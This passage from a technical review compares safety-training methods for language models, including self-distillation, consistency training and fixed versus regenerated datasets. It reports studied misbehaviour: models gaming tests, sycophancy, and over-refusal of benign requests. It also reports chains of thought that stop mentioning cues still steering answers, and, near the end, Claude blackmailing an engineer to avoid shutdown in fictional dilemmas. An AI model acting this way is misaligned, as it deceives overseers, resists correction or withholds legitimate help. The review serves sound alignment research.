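EOPSA addresses both problems. It limits responses to the longest length at which the copy still rescues at least 75% of them. In the run on Qwen3-1.7B, this limit rose from 128 tokens to 1,024 after 50 steps, as the student began writing safer openings. EOPSA also ignores tokens that an earlier analysis classified as unrelated to safety, which leaves about 2% of the total.

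After ordinary on-policy self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B responded safely to 83.5% of harmful requests. This rose to 86.1% with limits on response length, 89.2% with token selection, and 91.2% with both, as in EOPSA. Reasoning accuracy was 62.8% before training, 60.5% after ordinary self-distillation, and 61.7% after EOPSA. Generating responses also took about half as long with EOPSA. However, R1-Distill-7B refused 14.6% of benign requests after EOPSA, compared with 5.4% after ordinary self-distillation.

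*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts the correction to 50 vocabulary entries, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". Adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations makes it refuse without being instructed to. The student trains on its own responses to only 100 harmful prompts and no benign ones.

The rate of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its average ability score changed little, from 68.9% to 69.2%. But the models were already fairly safe, and on Llama-3-8B the rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. When Li and colleagues applied the correction to the whole vocabulary, Llama-3.2-3B's average on mathematics and programming fell from 44.9% to 41.1%. Using forward KL instead of reverse KL lowered the same average by 0.8 to 4.3 points across four models. All these runs used fresh responses, so training on fresh responses is not enough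 by itself to preserve a model's abilities.

### ThinkSafe against methods that keep sampling

Lee and colleagues argue that saved responses are a good compromise because generating new ones throughout training takes so long. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and about as good at reasoning, and it took about one-seventh of the time, including dataset creation. It also came close to on-policy self-distillation in safety and reasoning, again in much less time.

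This comparison used only the smallest Qwen3 model. *EOPSA* also tested three larger models, and GRPO made all three safer than ThinkSafe did. The gap was largest on R1-Distill-7B, where 85.4% of responses were safe with GRPO and 70.4% with ThinkSafe. GRPO also caused more over-refusal on all three models, such as 13.4% against 2.6% on Qwen3-1.7B. On-policy self-distillation with a basic instruction was safer than ThinkSafe by 1.1 to 5.2 points. It refused somewhat more benign requests, and its reasoning accuracy was within 1.4 points of ThinkSafe's.

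Han and colleagues report an even larger difference in training time than Lee and colleagues do. In Han and colleagues' experiments on jailbreaks, three BCT runs took about 0.3 hours in total and three OPCT runs took about 16 hours, though partly on different hardware. For sycophancy, six SFT runs took about 2.5 hours, including the time to generate the saved answers, while three OPCT runs took about 48 hours.

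ThinkSafe may therefore be good enough for a model that already refuses most harmful requests. In Fu and colleagues' tests, OPSA improved the safety score by only 0.3 points on Qwen3-8B, compared with 8.9 on R1-Distill-1.5B. Sampling at every step seems most worthwhile when the model starts out very unsafe, or when the developer expects prefill attacks or an attacker that adapts to the trained model, as in Han and colleagues' tests.

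A developer could also have the model write a new dataset at the start of each epoch, which was enough to prevent most forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The main comparisons by Han and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues include only responses saved before training and new ones generated at every step, so they do not show how much of the benefit two or three rounds of sampling could provide. ThinkSafe would be easy to adapt to test this. After each pass, the partly trained model would answer the same prompts again, with the refusal instruction on the harmful ones, and the safety classifier would filter its new responses as before.

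## Faults that self-generated targets preserve or add

Methods that train a model on its own responses assume that some prompt already makes the model behave well. In BCT that prompt is the clean request, and in ThinkSafe it is the request plus an instruction to refuse. Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training makes a model's existing good behaviour more robust but does not teach it new good behaviour.

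If the clean answers are faulty, the training copies the fault, even to prompts that used to make it less common. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice about combining medicines 30% of the time when a user asks plainly, and 50% of the time when the user claims to have done it before. Successful training lowers the second figure only to 30%. Suppose also that the rate is 10% when the user mentions being worried about side effects. If the developer treats that remark as a cue the model should ignore, the same training raises the rate to 30%.

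Steering can produce better targets when a developer knows what is wrong with the clean answers, but it doesn't fix faults that nobody has noticed.

### Filtering the clean answers

The obvious defence is to discard bad answers before training. If a share f of the answers is faulty, and a filter catches a share d of those without rejecting any good ones, then

faulty share after filtering = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd).

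If 20% of the self-generated targets have a fault, and a filter removes 90% of those and no sound targets, the faulty share falls to 2.4%. But if the developer did not build the filter to detect that fault, it removes almost none of the faulty targets and the share stays near 20%. ThinkSafe's safety classifier, for example, lets wrong answers through.

Sycophancy is especially hard to filter out because a response that agrees with the user can look helpful. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested this by sampling several responses from models that had been made sycophantic and training on the one that an independent reward model scored highest. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The average rise was just 1.5 percentage points, so using the reward model did little harm, but it didn't reliably reduce sycophancy.

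### Consistency training on models with known faults

That test was part of a larger experiment at the UK AI Security Institute on what happens when the starting model is faulty. The researchers created 108 faulty models by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters until each showed one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** gaming the way a task is scored, such as writing a program that only contains the answers to its tests.
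- **Emergent misalignment:** broad bad behaviour that follows from narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on a coincidence in the data, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. In the training examples the user was always right and the model agreed, and from these it learned to agree with wrong answers too.

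They then applied seven consistency methods: BCT, ACT, and five in which the model labels new prompts with its own responses and trains on them. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a comparison in which the model trains on its single most likely response to each prompt, with no selection.

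| Method | How it works | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Keeps the response with the highest average token probability | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Generates responses in three ways; a ranking model picks one | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Keeps an answer that matches the model's answer in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
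| Self-refinement | The model rewrites its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | The model scores its own response and learns both | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Matches outputs on clean and wrapped prompts | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Matches activations on clean and wrapped prompts | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Greedy self-training | No selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

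Before this training, reward hacking and sycophancy both appeared more than three-quarters of the time on average. Across the seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Spurious correlations were as likely to rise as to fall. Individual runs varied widely. For diverse decoding on reward hacking, the standard deviation was 28.6 points, larger than the average reduction.

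BCT and ACT had the largest effects, but the models they produced did little better than guessing on MMLU. A model that can barely answer questions may be unable to game a test, so some of the drop in reward hacking could come from lost ability. This is hard to judge because the paper's MMLU figures conflict. For the same 482 runs of the other five methods, the average score is about 52% in the breakdown by method but works out to about 33% from the breakdown by model.

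Larger models followed a different pattern. In the 10 runs that used the five labelling methods at 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose by 23.0 points on average and did not fall in any run, while emergent misalignment fell in all of them. The researchers suspect that larger models hack more coherently, but they trained each combination only once.

Consistency training also increased harmful compliance as a side effect. The average score on StrongReject, where a higher score means more harmful compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs.

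### Why sycophancy rose here and fell elsewhere

In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, BCT reduced sycophancy on all five models. Here sycophancy rose, and the type of method doesn't explain the difference. Five of the seven methods only make a model's own samples or formats agree, but sycophancy also rose with the other two, BCT and ACT, which pair clean prompts with wrapped ones. The rise was clear for ACT, which reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. For BCT, which reduced it in 7 of 20, the rise could be chance.

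*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* attributes the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose clean answers are usually not sycophantic, whereas the models in this paper were already sycophantic. A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B supports this explanation. With the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points when the researchers had built the faulty model from the base version, but hardly changed when they had built it from the Instruct version, whose earlier training seems to have protected it.

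This explanation fits BCT and ACT less well. The paper's example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no user's answer to agree with, so copying the response should not teach agreement. The implementation may be part of the problem. It compares the two prompts where their endings overlap, but in the paper's example the clean prompt ends with the numbers and the other ends by asking whether the user's answer is right. If the code matched unrelated words, it could have damaged the models in ways that would also explain the low MMLU scores.

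### Selection and the source of the labels

Choosing among several responses can make a fault more or less common. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are sycophantic, and a method keeps the highest-scoring of every three. If sycophantic responses always score higher, about 66% of the kept responses will be sycophantic (1 − 0.7³). If they always score lower, about 3% will be (0.3³). If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 30%.

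The paper proves a general version of this result, but in most of its tests the scores were almost unrelated to the faults. On reward hacking, training on one unselected response worked about as well as training on the best of up to 16. The paper concludes that most of the effect comes from how the labels as a whole differ from the model's usual output.

The source of the labels mattered more. When the researchers replaced half of them with labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the fault, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. With labels from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. These must be relative reductions, since the starting rate was only 22.8%. The two series should begin at the same value, so the gap between 19.5% and 24.9% roughly indicates the noise. Outside labels can therefore correct a fault that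 a model's own labels leave in place, but labels from a stronger model aren't necessarily better.

Sycophancy is a partial exception, because selection does seem to affect it. Greedy self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five labelling methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. However, only the multi-view method differed significantly from greedy self-training in a paired comparison, and most of the methods also sampled more randomly.

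The researchers suggest that sycophancy survives consistency training because it is so regular. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks varied from one response to the next. Training a model to give consistent responses would then reinforce a habit that appears in every sample and weaken one that appears only in some. The researchers advise reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards.

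### Correct suggestions lose influence too

Even a model that gives good answers to clean prompts can learn to ignore useful information. Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so their results don't show how their models would treat a user who was right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested both right and wrong suggestions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four methods: BCT, ACT, a method that matches attention patterns, and Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), a newer method based on reinforcement learning.

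One experiment used questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and added a suggestion, either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Each of the four methods reduced both rates by about the same amount. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller than the drop for wrong ones to 7 points larger.

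The user's suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 BCT training questions. For Gemma, the target disagreed with the suggestion in 144 of those 239, so BCT trained the model to keep its own answer even though the user was right.

In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues used the answer key to correct wrong targets when the suggestion was right and to drop them when it was wrong. This did not solve the problem, because the model followed both correct and wrong suggestions more often than after ordinary BCT. They consider reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers under both kinds of suggestion more promising, though it also needs an answer key.

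The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Every training suggestion came before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama slightly more likely to follow them than before training. Training BCT with suggestions in four positions extended the protection to the end of the prompt but halved it at the start for Llama.

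The underlying mechanism also remained after training. Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a small set of attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The methods seem to reduce the weight models give to suggestions without improving how well the models judge them.

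These experiments used small models that answered with a single letter. The researchers chose learning rates using a score that gave no credit for following a correct suggestion. Gautam and colleagues found a related problem in other settings, where methods that match internal quantities sometimes suppressed harmless behaviour along with the attack.

### Influence that models no longer mention

BCT can make it harder for developers to find out what influenced a model's answer by reading its chain of thought. Its targets never mention the cue, so a response that says "the user prefers B, but" differs from the target even if it reaches the right answer. The model can therefore lower its loss by not mentioning the cue, even if the cue still influences its answer.

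Imran and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. They trained the models to resist an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them with six kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. For questions where adding the cue switched the model's answer to the suggested one, they counted how often the response mentioned the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, both for the cue used in training and on average across the other five. Control models trained only on clean prompts showed no such drop.

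Chance may explain part of this. The models answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, and the researchers compared one response with the cue to one without it. A model that is guessing will sometimes switch to the suggested answer by chance, in which case the cue had no influence to mention. As training removes real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and the mention rate falls without any concealment. However, RMCT reduced switching on the other five cues at least as much as BCT did, without a similar fall in mentions, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

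Some models rarely mention the cue they followed even before training, so training can reduce this openness only slightly. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 answers that followed a cue, across all their models and cue types. GPT-3.5-Turbo mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of such answers before BCT and in none afterwards.

### Rate Matching Consistency Training

Imran and colleagues designed RMCT to make the final answers consistent while leaving the reasoning free. For each question, the model writes 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one, and a program records which of them pick the suggested answer. Each response to the wrapped prompt then earns

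reward = −(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where p is the share of wrapped responses that pick the suggested answer and p_ref is the share of clean ones. T is 1 if this response picks that answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time on the wrapped prompt and 5% on the clean one. A response that picks it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not earns −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14. Training with GRPO therefore makes the suggested answer less likely. As the two rates come together, both rewards shrink to zero.

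The reward does not depend on whether the response mentions the cue. After RMCT, neither model mentioned any of the other five cues significantly less often, and gpt-oss-20b mentioned them more often on average. However, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the training cue less often, so the method does not fully prevent the problem. Imran and colleagues warn that rewarding only final answers can still change how a model reasons.

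BCT reduced the influence of the training cue more than RMCT did. On Llama, the two methods did equally well on the other five cues. On gpt-oss-20b, RMCT reduced the average influence of those five cues. BCT did not, because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation.

Leaving the response free can also let the model learn shortcuts. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Gemma picked option D on 54% of clean questions after RMCT. A model that favours D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C, and this preference accounted for much of RMCT's advantage on Gemma. RMCT kept its advantage on Llama. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that might prevent this kind of drift by keeping the clean answer rates near their starting values, but they did not use it in their experiments.

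### When self-distillation lowers reasoning ability

Self-generated targets can be correct and still teach a model to reason badly. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation in which the teacher copy of the model sees information that the student does not. They gave the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model 100 difficult mathematics problems with different amounts of help, and counted its uses of ten words that often signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

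| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it had written while seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model could see the full solution, so it had no need to explore or check its work, and its responses became short and confident. A student model that learns to write this way will be just as confident when it doesn't have the solution.

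The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses that it had written after being given the full solution. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH-500. After training on 800 correct responses that it had written without help, it scored 51.0% and 90.9%. The model wrote both sets of responses and all were correct, so neither another writer's text nor wrong answers can explain the difference.

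The two sets also differed in length (about 2,000 tokens against 12,000), so the missing uncertainty might not be the cause. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with self-distillation. A companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), trained two Qwen models on their own reasoning without expressions of uncertainty. Their scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, fell from 13.3% to 6.7% (two fewer correct answers) and from 16.7% to 3.3% (four fewer).

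On-policy self-distillation samples new responses at every step, but it still lowered the R1-Distill model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% when the teacher's prompt included the full solution. Updating the teacher during training, even slowly, made the decline worse because the teacher became more confident as the student did. PolicyAlign also updates its teacher slowly, but it gives the teacher written guidelines instead of solutions, and the model maintained its ability scores.

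Confident reasoning does less harm when the problems are similar. Other researchers had found that self-distillation improved accuracy on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly raised scores on those problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. But scores on other mathematics tests fell, most of all with the smallest training set.

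Steered refusals are structured like the cases Kim and colleagues studied, although their work was not about safety. In ThinkSafe, the model writes its refusals after being told that the prompt is harmful, so it might learn to assume harm instead of checking for it. This would show up as over-refusal before it affected mathematics. The benign half of ThinkSafe's data consists of responses written without such help, which may be one reason its reasoning scores held up. BCT should carry less of this risk, because the clean prompt usually contains less information than the wrapped one.

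### Repeated self-training and model collapse

A developer who trains each new model on the previous one's outputs might also worry about model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that generative models trained this way deteriorate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the decline mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Suppose a model gives a particular kind of answer 1% of the time and the next model trains on 100 samples of its output. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the samples contains that answer, in which case a model that learns only from them cannot recover it.

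Keeping the original data changes the outcome. Take a very simple model that estimates an average from n real measurements, so that its squared error is σ²/n on average, where σ² is the variance of the measurements. Each generation then produces n synthetic measurements for the next. If these replace the old data, every generation adds another σ²/n, and after ten generations the error is ten times as large. If they join the old data, generation k adds only σ²/(nk²), because the new batch is one of k. The total error is then

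(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error. This limit gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem, partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) distinguishes between defining collapse as error that grows without limit, which accumulation prevents, and defining it as any lasting loss of quality. Under the second definition, even an error that levels off at 1.64 times its original size would count as collapse. *When Models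 Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

One round of training on filtered safety data does not closely resemble any of these settings. The model has already learned from a large body of human text, and a few thousand refusals do not replace it. The filter also adds information that did not come from the model. A single round can still narrow the model's responses or damage its abilities, but not through errors that build up over generations.

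Repeated rounds match these theories more closely, particularly if a developer keeps fine-tuning the same model instead of starting from a newly pretrained one. The main danger then may be a problem such as convergence on a few typical outputs or the amplification of quirks from earlier models, which *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes from growing error. A stock apology that passes the filter every time could become more common with each round, and so could a fault that the filter was not built to detect. The paper leaves the effect of human filtering to future work. Keeping the original data is also less straightforward in safety training than in these theories, because the oldest refusals may follow guidelines that the developer has since dropped.

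## Costs and upkeep of regenerated and fixed datasets

Every safety dataset contains prompts, but a developer doesn't have to keep the responses that go with them. With a fixed dataset, the developer trains one model after another on the same responses. With a regenerated dataset, the developer keeps only the prompts and has each new model write its own responses. For one new release, the work looks like this:

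| Step | Fixed dataset | Regenerated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the stored material | Prompts with approved responses | Clean prompts, wrappers or instructions, and filters |
| 2. Allow for changed guidelines | Find outdated responses, then rewrite or delete them | Revise the filters and instructions, and confirm that the model follows the new guidelines |
| 3. Produce the targets | Nothing to do | Have the new model respond to every prompt |
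| 4. Check the targets | Nothing to do for unchanged responses | Run the filters and read a sample |
| 5. Train | Fine-tune on the stored responses | Fine-tune on the new responses |
| 6. Test | Measure safety, over-refusal and ability | The same |

Regeneration saves people from writing responses and rewriting them when the guidelines change. As Irpan and colleagues point out, people still have to choose the clean prompts, design the wrappers and set the filters. People also have to check a new batch of responses for every model.

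Suppose a dataset has 10,000 responses and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, but a fixed dataset needs this only once. If the dataset is regenerated for each release and a person checks a sample of 500 new responses, that takes about 17 hours per release, so it would take 20 releases to match the 333 hours. If new guidelines require someone to recheck all 10,000 stored responses, the fixed dataset takes another 333 hours.

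A sample gives less assurance than a full reading. If 500 randomly chosen responses contain no faults, up to 0.6% of the batch could still be faulty (at 95% confidence), or 60 responses out of 10,000. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), the researchers removed empty and malformed responses and read samples from each category of harm, rather than assume that the generated responses were safe.

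A generation procedure that works for one model can fail for another. Han and colleagues could use every prompt-response pair from two of their models, but had to discard about one in seven from gpt-oss-20b, mostly because the reasoning was cut off. A developer can retry failed prompts, but this requires more generation. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had base models write reasoning and answers for 185,000 prompts. When a judge rejected all the attempts at a prompt, the model tried again with the judge's feedback, for up to three rounds. The model also saw a reference answer to each prompt, so this self-generated dataset still depended on stored answers.

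### Repeating a training run exactly

Regenerated responses are harder to reproduce because models usually generate text partly at random. A developer can save each batch, but the next model will still generate a different one. When a method samples new responses at every training step, nobody can read them before training starts.

Fixed responses make experiments easier to interpret. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) fixes them most strictly, using eight refusal templates and assigning one to each prompt by its ID, so every run uses the same targets. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes six training runs that used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers and varied only the share of general data, from 10% to 60%.

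The AI company Reflection also held its data constant when it enlarged the model that teaches safety to Beam, its open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), going from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by a relative 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. If each model had written its own targets, Reflection could not have separated the effect of size from that of different data.

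### What on-policy consistency training cost

Han and colleagues list the cost of their experiments on on-policy consistency training (OPCT). They used Tinker, a paid training service from Thinking Machines Lab, and calculated prices from its rates per token. These are the totals for sycophancy:

| Work | Runs | Hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, including generating the responses | 6 | 2.5 | $9 |
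| OPCT | 3 | 48 | $50 |
| Generating the test responses | 9 | 25 | $47 |

An average SFT run took 25 minutes and cost $1.50, while an average OPCT run took 16 hours and cost about $17. OPCT cost more because each training step involves generating and scoring several new responses, while SFT needs one pass over each saved response.

Price is probably a better guide to the amount of computation than running time. In the experiment on safety facts, one OPCT run took 30 hours and cost $1.73, while another took 12 hours and cost $17.34. The three OPCT runs in that experiment cost about $24 in total. One set of three SFT runs cost $7 and another $48, so OPCT isn't always the more expensive method.

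Testing a model cost about $5 in the sycophancy experiment, more than three times as much as generating its responses and training it with SFT. In the jailbreak experiment, training the attackers, running the attacks and measuring ability took about 72 hours, compared with 16 for OPCT training. Developers have to run such tests whichever dataset they train on, so regenerating responses once may add little to the total.

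These figures come from models of up to 30 billion parameters and don't include people's time. Longer chains of thought would take more compute to generate, especially for methods that sample at every step.

### Teaching behaviour that the model lacks

Stored responses can teach a model something it would not do by itself. To make a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B, safe, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used responses written by its instruction-tuned version, which was told to analyse how and why each request was harmful. A related model that already has the behaviour may be a good source of targets, since it probably writes much like the student.

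Responses from a stronger model can also improve general ability, though not necessarily safety. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on either self-generated data or data from Claude Sonnet. Sonnet's data led to higher average general ability (69.0% versus 63.7%) but also a higher attack success rate (26.2% versus 11.4%). A developer who cared most about general ability might reasonably prefer Sonnet's data.

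### Limiting the damage from fixed responses

A developer can also keep the old responses and change the training to protect the model's abilities. There are four common ways to do this.

Replay mixes general examples, such as ordinary questions and answers, into the safety data, so the loss rises if the model gets worse at them.

**Weight averaging**, or merging, combines the model's weights from before and after safety training:

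w = (1 − α) · w(before) + α · w(after).

With α = 0.5, a weight that training moved from 0.20 to 0.30 ends up at 0.25. This undoes some of the damage, but also some of the safety training.

Low-rank updates (LoRA) freeze each weight matrix W and train a correction BA, the product of two much thinner matrices. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, which Han and colleagues used in all their runs, B and A together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

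**Gradient projection** removes the part of each update that would affect general ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, propose a version called OGPSA. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it fastest, so training moves them the opposite way. The researchers calculate gradients on two small sets of general examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and turn them into two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂. They then replace the safety gradient g with

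g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂.

If a model has two weights, one protected direction u = (1, 0), and a safety gradient of (−3, 4), an ordinary training step raises the first weight, which increases the general loss. The projected gradient is (0, 4), so the step changes only the second weight. For a very small step, the general loss stays the same. Projection removes movement either way along u, so it also blocks changes that would have improved general ability.

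Sun and colleagues compared all four approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. For replay, they added 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback. Each cell in the table gives the average of four safety scores after SFT, followed by the average of six scores for general qualities such as knowledge and instruction following. Higher is better for both.

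| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 / 56.9 | 62.7 / 49.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 85.4 / 53.7 | 79.8 / 47.0 |
| SFT with replay | 68.4 / 52.0 | 65.2 / 46.5 |
| SFT with merging | 73.6 / 55.5 | 69.9 / 48.7 |
| SFT with LoRA | 88.1 / 52.5 | 77.7 / 45.6 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 83.1 / 55.7 | 80.1 / 48.7 |

Gradient projection recovered 2.0 of the 3.3 points of general ability that Qwen had lost and 1.7 of Llama's 2.3, with little effect on safety. Merging recovered almost as much, but made both models 10 to 12 points less safe.

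Replay did worst, lowering both safety and general ability compared with ordinary SFT. A possible reason is that the general examples came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by various other models, and so pulled the students away from their own way of responding. Chua and colleagues instead used replay with the model's own answers, which would avoid this problem.

LoRA didn't protect general ability either, although it trains far fewer weights. When the researchers followed SFT with direct preference optimisation, Qwen's IFEval score fell from 64.3% to 29.4% with LoRA but only to 64.0% with projection. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting depends more on how training changes the model's responses than on how far the weights move.

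OGPSA also needed less compute than replay. Ordinary SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA 2 hours 56 minutes and replay 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA processed only 4.4 million tokens, compared with 25.2 million for replay, because 100 to 200 examples were enough to estimate each protected direction.

Sun and colleagues report an average gain on Qwen of 39.1% for OGPSA and 33.9% for ordinary SFT. But this figure averages relative changes, which gives great weight to SimpleQA, a factual test on which Qwen started at only 3.3%. Ordinary SFT lowered that score to 0.8%, which counts as a 76% loss. Without SimpleQA, ordinary SFT has the higher average gain, at 46.2% compared with 42.5% for OGPSA. The separate scores for safety and general ability are more informative.

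The protected directions can go stale too. In a test with direct preference optimisation, Qwen scored 3.4% on SimpleQA when the researchers recalculated the directions every five steps, but 1.5% when they calculated them only once. Without any projection, it scored 1.6%.

Their main comparisons didn't include self-generated targets, so they don't show whether projection on old responses works better than ordinary SFT on new ones. A developer could also use both. None of the four methods corrects outdated guidelines, so a model can keep its mathematics scores and still learn an outdated style of refusal.

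### What developers report doing

Developers collected fresh data for each model version before anyone wrote about stale targets. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta gathered human preferences in weekly batches, and people compared responses written by the latest chat models. Its researchers had found that a reward model could quickly become less accurate when the chat model's responses changed. Meta used these preferences to train a reward model, not as targets, but renewed them for a similar reason.

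NVIDIA has both reused and replaced safety responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes safety responses that had passed a content-safety classifier. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused about 4,000 safety examples from that project in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. The two models share pretrained weights and came out about three months apart, so the risk of staleness was probably small. For a larger model, NVIDIA introduced an explicit framework for responding in sensitive situations, which *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) presents as the main advance over Nano in this area.

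For A.X K2, SK Telecom extended the recipe it had used for the previous model's safety data. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers revised their written safety specifications again and generated data in the new model's format. A separate reasoning model wrote the answers after reading whichever of 50 specifications applied to the request.

*How I Aligned Your Model* combines fixed and regenerated data. The researchers used one SFT dataset for every starting model, then had each model produce its own preference pairs. Each pair for a harmful prompt consisted of a refusal and an unsafe response that the model had given to that prompt.

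Reflection changed its prompts as well as its responses. In each round, it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model help with harm or refuse too much, and added those prompts to the next round's data. For the responses, Reflection followed OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and a second model rewrote the reasoning so that it didn't recite the guidelines. For the later reinforcement learning, Reflection dropped tasks the model already handled reliably.

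Regenerated responses aren't always self-generated. If another model writes them from revised guidelines, they follow the current rules but may still differ from what the student would write. Reflection partly addressed this in a later stage, when the final model learned from its safety teacher by on-policy distillation.

### Where Anthropic's training responses come from

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They had Claude generate similar scenarios and respond to them, then used a judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

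The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about values such as honesty and deference to human decisions while it wrote the responses, then removed those instructions before training. Both sets of responses showed good behaviour, but those written with the extra instructions included more explanation of why it was right.

In the most efficient dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a first response to each, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1%, as low as with 85 million tokens of the earlier data, which put Claude itself in a dilemma. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%. The same model wrote both versions, so the improvement didn't require a stronger teacher, but it did require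 more than sampling the model's usual responses and removing the bad ones.

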